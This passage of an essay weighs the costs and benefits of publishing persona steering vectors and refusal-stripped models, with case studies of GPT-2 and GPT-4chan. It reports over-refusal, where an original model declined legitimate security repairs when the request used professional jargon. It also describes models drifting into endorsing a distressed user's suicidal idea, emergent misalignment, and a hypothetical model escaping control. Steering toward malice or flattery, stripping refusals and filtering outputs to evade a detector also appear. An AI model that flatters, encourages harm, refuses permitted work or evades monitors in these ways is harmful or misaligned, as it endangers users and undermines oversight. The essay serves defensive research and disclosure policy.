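The risk depends largely on whom the extremist persona is hostile to. A model steered with a generic "evil" vector expresses contempt for its user, and most people would probably stop talking to it. A persona that acts like a recruiter would welcome the user and direct its contempt at outsiders. Users who already share its grievance would find it agreeable, and it might combine the validation and one-sided facts that Rathje and colleagues found in flattering chatbots.

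For everyone else, open extremism probably makes a persona less persuasive. People regarded chatbots that challenged their views as biased, and a persona that announces its allegiance gives them an obvious reason to discount what it says. This disadvantage may disappear once a user partly agrees. In the first conspiracy experiment by Costello and colleagues, people who were undecided about a theory rated the chatbot promoting it as more collaborative than the one attacking it, and no more biased. But across all four experiments, people rated the attacking chatbot slightly higher overall when both had followed their instructions, so the promoting chatbot's advantage is uncertain.

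On balance, a friendly manner seems more useful than a hostile one for holding someone's attention, and approval seems to matter more than doctrine to someone who already has a cause. A flattery direction may therefore deserve as much scrutiny as an "extremist" one, particularly in a model stripped of its refusals, which could otherwise interrupt the approval. Flattery directions also look harmless, and researchers often publish them to make models more honest, but anyone can reverse the sign to make a model flatter its users more.

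But ordinary chatbots flatter users without any steering, so p₁ − p₀ in the formula is small for a flattery vector unless the vector makes a model approve of things it would otherwise question. Flattery also affirms what the user already thinks, so it can strengthen a violent intention but is unlikely to give an ideology to someone who has none. The most worrying vector would produce a character that is warm to the user, one-sided about the facts and approving of violence, as a vector for a recruiter role might.

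### The missing experiment

No one has randomly assigned people who already sympathise with a violent cause to one of four chatbots (ordinary, flattering, hostile extremist or friendly extremist), had them talk to it for several weeks, and then recorded what they did. Only such an experiment could measure h₁ − h₀ directly and show which part of the character is responsible.

It would also have to be enormous. In the invented example used earlier, the yearly chance of a serious assault rises from 1 in 10,000 to 3 in 10,000. To have an 80% chance of detecting that rise at the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, each of two groups would need about

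7.85 × (0.0001 + 0.0003) ÷ 0.0002² ≈ 78,500 people,

where 7.85 is a constant that follows from the 80% and the 5%. The total of 157,000 is twice the size of the largest persuasion study so far. The researchers would expect about 8 assaults in one group and 24 in the other, so a successful experiment would have caused some 16 assaults.

No ethics committee could approve a trial that measured actual violence, even if the participants consented, because the victims would not have agreed to take part. Measuring only support for violence would need fewer people but would still mean deliberately making some of them more dangerous. A correction at the end has reversed beliefs that undecided people formed in one short conversation, but it might fail with committed sympathisers after a month, and participants could drop out before receiving it.

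Researchers can test parts of the question without exposing anyone to extremist doctrine. They could choose a harmless cause, such as a local planning dispute, give every chatbot the same facts, and vary only whether each one is warm or contemptuous towards the user and towards the cause's opponents. Over several weeks, they could record how often users return and whether they take small legal steps for the cause. This would show whether agreeableness makes users more likely to return and act.

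A researcher who is about to release a vector can run an easier test that needs no participants. The researcher gives the ordinary model, the stripped model and the model steered with the vector scripted conversations in which a user gradually reveals a violent plan. Human raters then count how many of each model's replies approve, stay neutral or object. Testing a flattery vector as well takes little extra work. If it produces as much approval as the extremist vector, restricting only the extremist one would still leave users able to get that encouragement through the flattery vector.

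## What research gains from open publication

Many defensive experiments require a harmful direction, a harmful dataset or a model without refusals. For example, researchers have to steer a model before they can test whether steering makes it encourage violence. But not all of these experiments require the materials to be public, which matters when deciding whether to release them.

### Monitoring a model's character

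Anthropic's persona vector study tested several defensive uses of directions for evil, sycophancy and making things up, on two small open-weight models. For the simplest, monitoring, the researchers gave a model instructions that encouraged or discouraged a trait to varying degrees and measured its activations along the trait's direction. Activation along the evil direction rose before the model began an evil reply, so a monitor could in principle intervene before the user sees any of it.

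A company that wants such a monitor for its own model can seldom use directions published for another model, because unrelated models have different activations. It needs to know that the method works and how to apply it. The published directions mainly help people who run the same open-weight model or want to check the study's measurements.

### Screening training data and preventing bad traits

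Training a model on examples of one narrow fault can make it behave badly in general, an effect called emergent misalignment. In Anthropic's experiments, training on wrong answers to maths problems made models more evil, more sycophantic and more likely to make up facts, which would have been hard to predict from reading the dataset.

A persona vector can give some warning, before training, that an example will push a model towards a trait. The researcher scores the example's reply along the vector, then scores the model's own reply to the same question. If the first scores 3.0 for evil and the second 0.5 (invented figures), training on the example should push the model towards evil. Anthropic tested this on a large public collection of real conversations. Models trained on the highest-scoring examples showed more of the trait than models trained on random ones, even after an AI filter had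 removed the examples that displayed it openly. Requests for romantic role-play, for instance, scored high for sycophancy.

Screening training data is probably the most valuable use of published directions for anyone worried about persona datasets, since the harmless-looking facts about Hitler would also get past a human reader. But Anthropic's tests covered general traits, and an "evil" vector may not flag a dataset that teaches an ideology. In a related approach, *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) compares a model trained on faulty data with one trained on sound data from the same field, which cancels out changes due to the subject, and looks for the internal features that still differ.

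Anthropic also tried to remove bad traits. Subtracting the "evil" vector after training worked but made the models less capable. Adding it during training, a method called preventative steering, worked better and caused little or no loss on a standard test of general knowledge. Training changes a model's weights until its replies fit the data, and if the vector already supplies the malice, the weights change less. The researchers then remove the vector, which removes most of the malice.

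One reader questioned that claim in an online discussion, citing a result where the evil score fell from about 90% to 50% while the knowledge score fell from 58% to 50%. It is unclear from the comment whether the model was steered during or after training, and a loss of that size would be less surprising after training. In another discussion, a member of the team described a preliminary check with sound medical data, where there was no malice to prevent. The steered model scored 72.3% for knowledge, compared with 68.8% for a model trained without steering and 72.4% for the original. This was one informal run on one dataset, so it isn't conclusive, but it is some evidence against a large hidden loss of knowledge.

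*Shifting the Gradient* (2026) investigates why preventative steering protects models. For this study, other researchers used Anthropic's published description to compute their own "evil" vector, and they generated thousands of evil training examples. The work would have been much harder if Anthropic had withheld the description, but the researchers did not need its vector files.

### Keeping a model in its ordinary character

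A model can also slip into a harmful character when nobody has asked for one. Lu and colleagues had three leading AI models play users in conversations of up to 15 rounds. The models under test stayed close to their ordinary manner in conversations about coding or writing, and drifted furthest when users described emotional problems or pressed them about their own nature. The content of the user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the Assistant Axis, so the drift was largely a reaction to that message.

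Some of the resulting conversations resemble the danger Hunter described, in which a chatbot encourages someone who has no other company. One simulated user in distress grew attached to a model, stopped wanting to talk to anyone else and finally wrote of leaving the world behind, an idea the model endorsed. Another model promised lifelong companionship to a user who had sworn off all other people.

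To prevent this, Lu and colleagues set a floor for the model's score on the axis. If a reply scores above the floor, nothing happens. If it scores below, the method adds just enough of the axis to bring it back up:

**new activation = old activation + (floor − score) × axis**

With a floor of 8, the method leaves a reply that scores 9 unchanged and adds five times the axis to one that scores 3. It therefore changes only replies that have drifted, whereas ordinary steering changes all of them.

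Lu and colleagues tested the floor on 1,100 combinations of a harmful question and a role-playing prompt designed to get it answered. The floor cut harmful replies by nearly 60% without lowering scores on tests of knowledge, maths, following instructions and emotional intelligence. Without it, the prompts drew harmful answers 65% to 89% of the time, depending on the model, so a 60% cut would still leave a rate of roughly 26% to 35%. The researchers also used these same tests to choose the best of many settings, which probably makes the result look slightly better than it is. In replays of the conversations with distressed users, models with the floor suggested contact with other people and recognised the suicidal messages as signs of serious distress.

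Publishing the axis seems to help defenders considerably more than attackers, since pushing a model the other way along it raised harmful answers only slightly. The floor also worked without a vector for any particular villain. In one replayed conversation, a model told to play a broker of insider information kept the role but refused the user's unethical requests or suggested ethical alternatives. A laboratory that only wants to stop a model from giving harmful answers in an extremist role may not need an extremist vector. It would need something more specific to tell which character the model had adopted.

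Lu and colleagues put their code and full transcripts online, and later work has built on the idea. *Many Are My Names* (2026) constructs its own direction between the assistant and other personas, modelled on the Assistant Axis. *ContextEcho* (2026) tested 23 leading models from 10 organisations for drift and found it in long coding sessions, where Lu and colleagues had seen little drift. It mostly affected tone and how the models presented themselves, which is less alarming than the drift in the conversations about suicide. A single reminder, which requires no access to a model's activations, largely restored the models' usual manner.

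### Finding traits that a model refuses to show

Researchers normally need examples of a character to compute its vector, but some models refuse to provide them. Zeng and colleagues could not get a single evil example from a safety-trained open-weight model, so they used a version that someone else had altered and put online. This version put finishing a task above honesty or consent. The "evil" vector computed from it also worked on the unaltered model, producing an average evil score of up to 61.6 out of 100. The standard deviation was 44.4, so many replies were thoroughly evil and many others were barely evil.

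Developers can learn from this that a model may still have a trait that it refuses to show. Zeng and colleagues also used vectors to audit milder behavior. A psychologist judged 17 ways a model might behave as a therapist and considered ten of them undesirable, such as reassuring a patient too early. Steering could strengthen all ten in both models tested, which matters to anyone planning to offer a therapy chatbot.

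Zeng and colleagues withheld the "evil" vector and its examples, though reviewers and legitimate researchers may be able to get them on request. Others can still repeat the experiment as long as the altered model remains online. If its maker or the hosting site deletes it, the withheld files may become the only way to check the result.

### Stripped models as research tools

Training a hate speech detector requires hateful text, and real examples are often scarce. Casula (2024) added about 30,000 machine-written examples to 1,000 real posts (*A Target-Aware Analysis of Data Augmentation for Hate Speech Detection*). Detection of hatred based on origin, religion or disability improved by more than 10% on F1, a score that combines how many hateful posts a detector catches with how many of its alarms are correct.

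Ordinary models often refuse to write such material, and *Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods* (2025) gives this as one reason for using models stripped of their refusals. Moskvoretskii and colleagues used a stripped model to draft their stories about malicious characters. An experiment in *Willing but Unable* (2026) asked models to add a security flaw to safe code, to distinguish models that wouldn't do it from those that couldn't. Automatic checkers flagged 473 of the 630 outputs from stripped models.

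Researchers do not always need a stripped model, however. *ShriNep@EEUCA 2026* (2026) had only 24 real examples of extremism for its detector and generated 100 more with an ordinary open-weight model, despite the model's safety filters. *IYKYK* (2025) warns that safety training could limit how well models handle extremists' coded language. The best of the ordinary models it tested still reached an F1 of 64.4% at spotting the in-group vocabulary of Stormfront, a white supremacist forum, and 80.0% for that of incels, an online subculture hostile to women.

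The most careful comparison of models with and without refusals comes from defensive security work. In *Beyond Refusal*, Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026) gave both versions of a model the same code and asked them to find and repair security flaws. The gap between the versions was largest for repairs to Java programs, with 177 attempts by each version.

| Stage reached | Original model | Stripped model |
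|---|---|---|
| Usable answer | 29.9% | 67.8% |
| Repair fits into the program | 24.9% | 65.0% |
| Program still builds | 9.0% | 32.8% |
| Known attack no longer works | 1.7% | 6.8% |
| Passes every test | 1.1% | 3.4% |

Much of the gap came from how the researchers worded the request. With neutral wording, the original model gave usable answers for 32 of 59 flaws. That number fell to 13 when the request mentioned that the user had permission to inspect the code, and to 8 when it used professional security jargon. The wording hardly affected the stripped model's results.

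With neutral wording, the original model did at least as well as the stripped model at the final stage, fully repairing 15 of 195 flaws across Java, Python and C or C++, compared with 10. The three sets of tests define success slightly differently, and the gap is small enough to be chance, but a defender could evidently get much of the benefit of stripping by rephrasing the request. Results on other tasks were mixed. Stripped versions were better at pointing to the faulty line in both model families tested, with correct first guesses rising from 9.0% to 10.1% in one and from 4.1% to 7.0% in the other. The original was about one point better in one family, and one point worse in the other, at deciding whether code was faulty at all.

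A later study, *Abliterated, but Better?* (Zabihi and Pelaseyed, 2026), gives less support to stripped models. It compared original and stripped versions of two newer models on 78 tasks from one security test and 120 from another. One stripped model solved three fewer tasks than its original on the first test and two more on the second, differences that chance could explain. The other tied with its original on the first test and did clearly better on the second, solving 36 tasks to the original's 22. But an AI reviewer found no refusals in excerpts from the original models' runs, so the extra successes may have nothing to do with removing refusals. The excerpts were incomplete and could have missed some.

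Hunter suggested to NPR that police may also use stripped models to play the attacker in simulations of terrorist attacks, but he gave no example. Demonstrations are better documented. NCITE (2026) showed members of Congress unrestricted models in September, and Tech Against Terrorism included two stripped models in its benchmark as a worst case. Its article on the pilot, *Guardrails Under Test*, acknowledges that a stripped model may behave quite differently from the original. This is a particular problem for simulations, because a simulated attacker may be bolder than a real one if stripping makes the model more optimistic, as it did in Fafuła's experiment on share prices.

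### What replication would lose

Other researchers need different things in order to check or extend each kind of work.

| Use | What others need | What they lose if it is withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Finding and method | Without the vector, an exact check of the scores |
| Screening training data | Method and test datasets | Without the datasets, a like-for-like repeat |
| Steering during training | Finding and method | Without the vector and examples, the time to rebuild them |
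| Limiting drift | Method, ideally with code | Without the code, time and some certainty about details |
| "Evil" vector from an altered model | The altered model or the vector | Without both, any direct check |
| Comparing security work | The exact stripped model | Without it, any direct check |
| Writing test material | The finished material | Without the stripped model, a check on how it was made |
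| Simulating attackers | A stripped model for the agency | Nothing, if the agency makes its own |

Withholding a vector's numbers does little harm to research in most of these cases. Replicating a study with a recomputed vector also tests whether the method gives the same result when other researchers use it, which a replication with the original file cannot do. The original is more useful when a replication fails, because researchers can use it to check whether their own vector was at fault.

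Results about stripped models depend much more on the particular file. Zabihi and Pelaseyed recorded the exact version of each model they used. In results from commercial providers on the same 120 tasks, the original version of the second model did better than the stripped one, the reverse of their own result. The providers' records did not identify the exact versions, so nobody can tell whether different files, software or grading caused the reversal. A ready-to-run altered model is the easiest of the five kinds of release to misuse, and replication depends on it most. But replication requires only that other researchers can obtain the file, which need not be open to everyone.

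None of these experiments used a vector for a named violent ideology. The experiments support publishing methods and general findings about harmful characters, but a researcher who wants to publish an extremist vector needs a further argument. One might be that the vector detects extremist replies that an "evil" vector misses. The researcher could test this before release.

### The case against creating an "evil" vector

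Some people think researchers should not make these directions at all. In an online discussion of the persona vector study, one commenter called extracting "evil" features one of the most irresponsible things an AI developer could do. The commenter warned that a single mistaken line of code might add the vector to a model in public use, or that a model might escape human control while the vector was active during training. The commenter concluded that a responsible developer keeps no such vectors in its data or code. A second commenter thought this was too harsh for current models but agreed with it for a strongly superintelligent one.

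Experiments give some support to the worry about accidents. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that vectors taken from models trained to write insecure code caused broad misbehaviour when added to another model as it ran. The steered models misbehaved more often than the models the vectors came from. Their weights were unchanged, so a safety test of the weights alone would have missed the problem. The paper recommends testing a deployed system's weights together with any steering it uses. Vectors from models trained on secure code had no comparable effect, so the danger comes from particular directions.

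Models form the direction early in training, so it exists whether or not anyone saves it, and deleting the file doesn't make a model safe. Accidents are still a concern, because a programmer can add the vector by mistake only if someone has computed it.

Another reply is that preventative steering uses the vector only during training, so the finished model runs without it. This is convincing if the developer keeps the training code separate from the public service. It does not apply to monitoring, which needs the vector while the model is running. But a monitor only reads activations, so an error in it would produce a false alarm or a missed detection. A safeguard that subtracts the vector changes activations, so a wrong sign would add the vector instead and make the model worse.

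A rule against storing "evil" vectors would be hard to apply consistently. Reversing the sign of a kindness vector gives roughly a cruelty vector, so the rule would have to cover many of the directions that developers use to make models behave well. The Assistant Axis is safer to store, because a sign error with it should do less damage than one with an "evil" vector.

Developers can also get some of the protection without a vector. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) describes adding to the training data a sentence that tells the model it is evil. The model behaves much better once the sentence is removed. If this worked as well as preventative steering, the objection would be much stronger, because the vector would be an unnecessary risk. But the bad behaviour can come back. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) applied the technique to data that leads models to identify as Hitler. With one version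 of the added sentence, the models never identified as Hitler under ordinary conditions, but they did 90% of the time when the sentence was put back. Without any instruction, they gave misaligned answers 2% of the time, compared with 11% for models trained without the technique, but this rose to 13% under some test instructions. Preventative steering may have a similar weakness, since it also supplies the bad trait from outside during training.

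How justified the worry is that a model might use the vector on itself depends on how capable the model is. A small open-weight model has no way to change its own activations, and anyone who accidentally steers it into malice can switch it off. A system that could rewrite the code it runs on could probably compute the vector again from published descriptions, so deleting the file would only slow it down. The worry is most justified during the part of the training run when the vector is active. If a model were capable enough to break out of its test environment, its developer would have good reason not to make it malicious even for an hour, because a mistake might be impossible to undo.

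## Disclosure rules from security research, biology and earlier AI releases

Researchers in other fields also produce knowledge that helps both attackers and defenders, and the rules for publishing it vary by field. People who find flaws in software usually publish them after a delay. Biologists who work with dangerous pathogens may face a review before the experiment and pressure to leave out methods when they publish. AI developers have tried releasing models in stages and limiting who can download them. Each rule depends on facts about its field, some of which do not hold for a persona vector.

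### Giving the maker time to repair a flaw

In coordinated vulnerability disclosure, a researcher who finds a software flaw first reports it privately to the maker. The researcher publishes the details once the maker has released a patch or an agreed period, often 90 days, has passed. CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that has coordinated such reports for decades, describes the aim as letting defenders act without increasing attackers' advantage.

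The maker of an open-weight model can publish a corrected version but cannot repair copies that people have already downloaded. The person who installs an ordinary software patch is usually a potential victim who wants the protection, whereas someone who wants an extremist persona has no reason to install the corrected model. The persona vector would still work on the old weights after a 90-day disclosure delay.

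CERT/CC points out that an agreement between a researcher and a maker to wait before publishing does not bind adversaries or anyone else who notices the same flaw. Someone else could find the same persona vector at any time, because the method for finding it is public.

Private reporting still helps when someone can change the system. If a tester finds before release that a persona vector also switches off a model's refusals, the developer can retrain the model or withhold the weights. Companies that run a released open-weight model for customers can add a monitor to their service. If the prompts in a persona dataset also work on a commercial chatbot, its owner can block them.

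Companies can quickly fix flaws in AI systems they host. According to the law firm Burges Salmon, US government testers found two flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, and OpenAI fixed them within one business day. The UK's AI Security Institute found more than a dozen weaknesses in the safeguards of OpenAI systems, which also led to fixes. Because OpenAI runs these systems itself, a fix reaches every user at once.

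Outsiders who find a flaw in an AI system often do not know where to report it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, argue that companies can usually block a way around their safeguards once they hear of it, but researchers have no safe and reliable way to tell them. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors*, examined 264 companies and found that 36% offered no channel for reports and only 18% explicitly mentioned risks specific to AI.

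*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a single form that can send one report to several developers, coordination centres and incident databases. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues surveyed 12 existing systems and consulted 49 experts. Anthropic's, Google's and OpenAI's forms each accept reports only about that company's products, so someone who finds a flaw affecting all three has to report it three times. *FLARE-AI*'s definition of a flaw covers any behaviour that lets a user violate a safety policy, which is broad enough to include a persona vector.

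A shared form would suit a method or dataset that produces the same persona in many models. Nine of the 12 existing systems provide for public disclosure, so the researcher would do better to describe the vector than to attach it. If a model has already been released, a report to its developer can improve only the next model.

### Reviewing the work before it starts

A committee may review an experiment on a dangerous pathogen before it begins, and the researchers may have to leave methods out of the paper. Withholding methods is hard to sustain. In late 2011 a US advisory board asked *Science* and *Nature* to leave out details of experiments that had made bird flu spread between ferrets. In 2012 the board changed its advice after seeing revised papers, and both journals published the methods.

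Secrecy makes the most sense where no good defence exists. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) gives the example of viruses that are very hard to vaccinate against. Knowing how to make such a virus helps an attacker, but defenders cannot easily use that knowledge to protect people. The case for publishing would be stronger if scientists could develop a treatment within a reasonable time.

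Withholding the method for an ordinary persona vector would achieve almost nothing, because anyone can read Anthropic's description and run it on cheap hardware. Withholding would make more sense for a new technique that made detailed ideological personas easy to extract where existing methods mostly failed. Such a technique would be more dangerous to publish than a single vector, because it could produce many more vectors.

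Prior review suits persona research better, provided it comes early. Before anyone has collected extremist texts, a reviewer can ask whether researchers could answer the same scientific question with a non-violent doctrine, and who will hold the files. But enforcement is weaker than in biology, because pathogen work needs a laboratory, whose owner can refuse permission, while a student can start persona research on a rented graphics processor without telling anyone.

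AI conferences mostly consider ethics after the experiments are over. In *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review*, Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues (2026) studied papers that reviewers at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, had flagged on ethical grounds. They found 446 that were rejected or withdrawn and later appeared in a new version.

| Change related to the flagged concern | Papers |
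|---|---|
| None | 217 |
| Mainly wording | 153 |
| Methods, procedures or both | 76 |

Only 17% of the papers changed in substance. Authors often made concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, then dropped those concessions after rejection. The figure may understate the effect of review because it excludes projects that authors abandoned after a flag. Some of the flags may also have been mistaken.

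Late review could still work for a persona vector because a release is easier to change than a finished experiment, but not if the researchers have already posted the files with an early version of the paper. Nishi and colleagues propose that authors confidentially disclose earlier flags when they resubmit a paper, and that conferences require an ethics submission before the full paper. *Reflection, Education, Consistency* (2026), a study of ethics practice at security conferences, mentions a similar idea from other security researchers, who proposed "Federated Review Boards" for early ethical review in a 2024 paper.

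Reviewers cannot rely on researchers to raise the risks themselves. *[Extended] Ethics in Computer Security Research* (2025) reports that 839 of 1,154 papers at the four main security conferences in 2024 did not discuss ethics. Of the papers on AI hacking agents covered by *Recognition Without Mitigation* (2025), 57% acknowledged possible misuse but only 15% reported a concrete countermeasure. *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?* (2026) reports that when a major natural language processing conference required authors to answer a checklist question about risks, their justifications were often vague or merely stated that there were no risks. Because it is easy to acknowledge misuse, a reviewer of a persona paper should ask what the researchers did about it.

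*NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) proposes that NeurIPS, another leading conference, tie the strength of a claim to who can inspect the evidence. Public evidence would fully support a claim. If publishing the evidence would create a serious risk of misuse, a confidential panel or approved auditors could inspect it instead, and it would support a strong but qualified claim. If nobody outside the team could see the evidence, the claim could appear only as context.

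The proposal covers safety claims about the most capable models, so most persona papers would fall outside it, but the principle still applies to them. If researchers withhold an extremist vector and say that it makes the model no more dangerous than a prompt does, readers have little reason to accept that unless someone independent has tested the vector.

### Ideas, data and templates

Withholding a file may leave most of the danger in place. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard as a risk from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it, and classifies these hazards partly by the form the information takes.

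An idea hazard is a general idea that creates risk even without details, because a capable person can work them out. The discovery that directions control a model's character was one, and nobody can withdraw it. A report that a vector works well for a particular violent movement adds a smaller one, the idea that such a vector is worth trying to make.

A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. The numbers in a persona vector are also data, and having them saves the user the work of computing them. But they are most useful with the model they came from, so they become less useful as people move to newer models.

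Bostrom uses "template hazard" for the risk created by an example that others can imitate. His examples include bad role models and the processes and organisation that give one firm an advantage over another. The closest equivalent here is a complete project folder for one ideology, with its sources, prompts, scoring rules and code. Somebody could follow it for a different ideology or for next year's model, so it may stay useful for longer than the vector. Researchers who withhold only the vector remove the data hazard but not the template hazard.

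Two other hazards affect how researchers write about their results. An attention hazard is the risk of drawing attention to an especially effective option, even one that is already public. A paper that ranked violent ideologies by how convincingly a model could voice them would save a propagandist some searching. The second hazard is that vivid presentation can stir harmful states of mind that a dry account would not, which is a reason to leave the persona's most vivid speeches out of the paper.

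Bostrom warns that clumsy attempts to suppress an idea often backfire, because an adversary may infer from the secrecy that the idea is valuable. So a short, plain note saying that the researchers have not released the vector is safer than a press release describing the model as too dangerous to share.

### Whether attackers or defenders gain more

Shevlane and Dafoe ask whether publishing research increases or reduces misuse overall. They wrote partly in response to AI researchers who borrowed arguments for openness from computer security, where a patch is often quick to write and easy to distribute. Their framework lists the conditions that determine how much publication helps people misuse the research and how much it helps others prevent that misuse.

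The first factor for attackers is whether they would get the knowledge even without publication. They could easily find a generic "evil" vector themselves, but a persona with a detailed doctrine would probably be harder to find. One attacker might also share a vector with many others, since it is only a small file.

Shevlane and Dafoe exclude two arguments that many researchers would make for publishing, that another team will soon publish the same thing and that earlier papers already contain most of it. They want each team to ask what decision it would like the whole field to make, since otherwise every team can excuse itself by pointing to the others. This conflicts with the marginal risk test, which counts existing publications as substitutes. The marginal risk test seems right for papers already online, because withholding a new vector cannot remove them. Shevlane and Dafoe have the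 better argument about papers that other teams might publish later, because those teams may be waiting to see what everyone else does.

The next factor is whether attackers can use what they read. Few extremists follow machine learning research, and even fewer could apply a vector on its own, though they would not need that skill to use a ready-to-run altered model. Publication most helps people in what Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone", who can apply the knowledge but could not discover it themselves. Publishing code extends this zone to less skilled people.

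They also consider how easily defensive knowledge can be used for offense, and the reverse. Blueprints for a uranium centrifuge, for example, do not help anyone build a better bunker. A persona vector is at the other extreme, because the same vector can be used to detect a persona or to produce it.

Defenders gain from publication only if they learn something they would not have learned otherwise. Companies gain little from a vector made for someone else's model, but it may save a small research group weeks of work. Researchers have been warning about extremist language models since at least 2019, so one more demonstration adds little as a warning unless it reveals a new weakness. A vector for one obscure movement is also unlikely to bring many new people to work on defences.

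The remaining factors are whether a solution exists and how easily it spreads. A superficial change to a model is unlikely to remove a direction that forms early in training. A central service can add a monitor for all its customers, but nobody can make the owner of a private copy of the model install one. Shevlane and Dafoe argue that misuse of AI often exploits ordinary social habits, which are harder to fix than code. They cite a fraud in which criminals imitated a chief executive's voice on the phone. A recruiting persona would similarly exploit loneliness or a grievance.

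Detection is only a partial defence. "Defending Against Neural Fake News", which introduced the fake-news generator Grover, reports that when Grover's detector was used to filter out the articles it could recognise, the remaining ones were harder to detect. An operator with a published extremism vector could likewise keep only the replies that score low on it. This is a reason to give a detector to moderators without publishing it.

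On these factors, a new method for monitoring personas probably helps defenders at least as much as attackers, because companies can apply it centrally. A working vector for a named violent movement helps attackers more than defenders, though perhaps only slightly, since few attackers could use it. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will reduce security in a significant fraction of cases. They deliberately leave out the other benefits of publishing, such as scientific progress and scrutiny of laboratories, so a finding that publication would reduce security is not by itself a reason to withhold.

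### The staged release of GPT-2, 2019

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs, but released only the smallest of its four versions. It feared that people would use the larger ones to write fake news, impersonate others or automate abuse. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes how OpenAI released the rest over nine months.

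| Month in 2019 | Parameters in the version released | Published with it |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | The announcement |
| May | 355 million | Sample texts from all four versions, for building detectors |
| August | 774 million | First edition of the report |
| November | 1.5 billion | A detector that was about 95% accurate |

Meanwhile OpenAI watched public forums with a history of disinformation or hate. It found people discussing misuse, but they showed little technical skill and weren't clearly sharing malicious code. The discussion had declined by mid-May. OpenAI attributed the discussion to press coverage of the original announcement, which fits Bostrom's warning about attention.

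OpenAI also gave four outside organisations access for research. Cornell University asked 200 people per version to rate the credibility of machine-written news stories. The average score was 6.07 out of 10 for the 355-million version, 6.72 for the next largest and 6.91 for the largest. The last two scores were statistically indistinguishable, which supported releasing the largest version once the second-largest was public. But when each version is compared only with the one before it, every release can be justified without anyone assessing the total change from first to last.

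A team at the Middlebury Institute's centre on terrorism, including McGuffie and Newhouse, ran the extremism tests. They assembled texts from four ideologies (white supremacist, jihadist, anarchist and Marxist-Leninist), trained a version of GPT-2 on each, and generated about 50 passages from each version. Each version soon used the vocabulary of its sources, and topic-sorting software clearly separated the passages by ideology. In one lapse, the white supremacist version produced several lines attacking Christianity before returning to attacks on Islam, apparently because one of its sources had quoted opposing arguments to rebut them.

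The Grover detector recognised a much smaller share of these passages than of ordinary GPT-2 text. But it hardly ever mistook human writing for a machine's, so the team suggested that an account would merit suspicion if even 1% or 2% of its posts were flagged. The tests did not show that the passages would persuade anyone, and vocabulary is only a rough measure of ideology.

OpenAI published the Middlebury report as an appendix, with its sources, procedure and sample passages. The partnership had thus restricted access to the larger models but released a method for making extremist models. Anyone could have applied that method to the smaller models, which were already public.

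Others copied GPT-2 before OpenAI had released the largest version. By August, two master's students at Brown University had published a similar model, partly to prove that they could. A student in Munich also replicated GPT-2 but decided not to release it after talking to other researchers. OpenAI accepted that keeping the largest version secret would no longer work, because it had described the model and released smaller versions.

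The delay was useful because people used the time to build detectors, test readers and compare versions. Whether the delay also prevented misuse is unknown. OpenAI found little misuse of the versions already available, but it could not observe skilled groups working in private, and the models may have been too weak to be worth misusing. Access agreements took extensive negotiation, and OpenAI concluded that no standard agreement would fit every case. It also noted that each additional partner raised the risk of a leak.

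A persona vector has no smaller versions to release first, so a researcher would have to stage the release by type of material. The researcher could first publish the finding with results from the tests described earlier, then the code, and finally the vector, or never release the vector at all. Pausing between stages is useful only if the researcher would stop after a bad result. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) lists staged release as one of six levels of access to a model, from fully closed to fully open.

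### GPT-4chan, 2022

On 3 June 2022 Yannic Kilcher, an AI researcher with a popular YouTube channel, released a video about a model he had trained on posts from 4chan's "politically incorrect" board, which is full of racist and antisemitic abuse. He started from GPT-J, a public model, and used a dataset that others had published. He then used the model to run bots on the board, which wrote over 30,000 posts in a few days without disclosing that they were bots. The Gradient (2022) gives a detailed account.

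He put the model on Hugging Face with a warning about its likely output. He also published code for running it on a server, but not the code for the bots. Fortune (2022) quotes him describing the model as "quite vile".

Hugging Face changed its policy several times within days. In *Decision to Post*, a discussion on the model's page, the user KCramer asked why Kilcher had let the model post unfiltered. The company's chief executive replied that he disapproved of the experiment but had kept the model available, without the online demonstration, because it might help researchers study such material. After more criticism, the company rushed out a feature that made users accept conditions before downloading, and soon afterwards it disabled downloads.

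In the same discussion, a doctor who researches safety proposed copying the rules for sensitive medical data. Applicants would describe their project and sign an agreement, and some medical datasets also require a course in research ethics. Kilcher responded by asking for a concrete harm that his model made possible and that GPT-2, GPT-J or a list of swear words did not. The Gradient replied that the model saved a would-be abuser the work of training one, and that a few days without a documented victim proved nothing.

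In another discussion on the site, *Conditions for availability*, Kilcher, writing as ykilcher, then offered to accept warnings, registration or other conditions. A Hugging Face employee announced that the company would block the model indefinitely because it could find no licence or gate that would ensure purely scientific use. That is a demanding standard, since no gate can guarantee what people do with a file. A gate set up at the start could still have kept out casual users and recorded who had a copy.

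By then, people had downloaded the model over 1,400 times, and several had put copies elsewhere. A writer for a California company later said the company would make extra backups of models that sites might consider inappropriate. The restriction therefore made the model harder to find but left copies available, and it gave some people a motive to preserve it.

On 21 June two Stanford professors, Percy Liang and Rob Reich, circulated an open letter condemning the deployment of GPT-4chan, and 360 people had signed it by 5 July. The signatories objected to the deceptive posting but accepted that a researcher might have good reasons to train a model on toxic speech, such as detecting it. The letter is therefore a precedent against using bots on people who have not agreed to an experiment, but a much weaker one against sharing the model with researchers.

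Kilcher contacted Hugging Face a few weeks before the release, but this did not help because the company's access gate was not ready and nobody asked him to wait. A staff member later said the company should have asked. The debate began only after the file was public, whereas GPT-2's developers had used a delay to gather evidence.

### When each rule fits

The rules can be combined, and the right one depends on what a researcher has and who can still act on it.

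| Rule | It fits when | Example in persona research |
|---|---|---|
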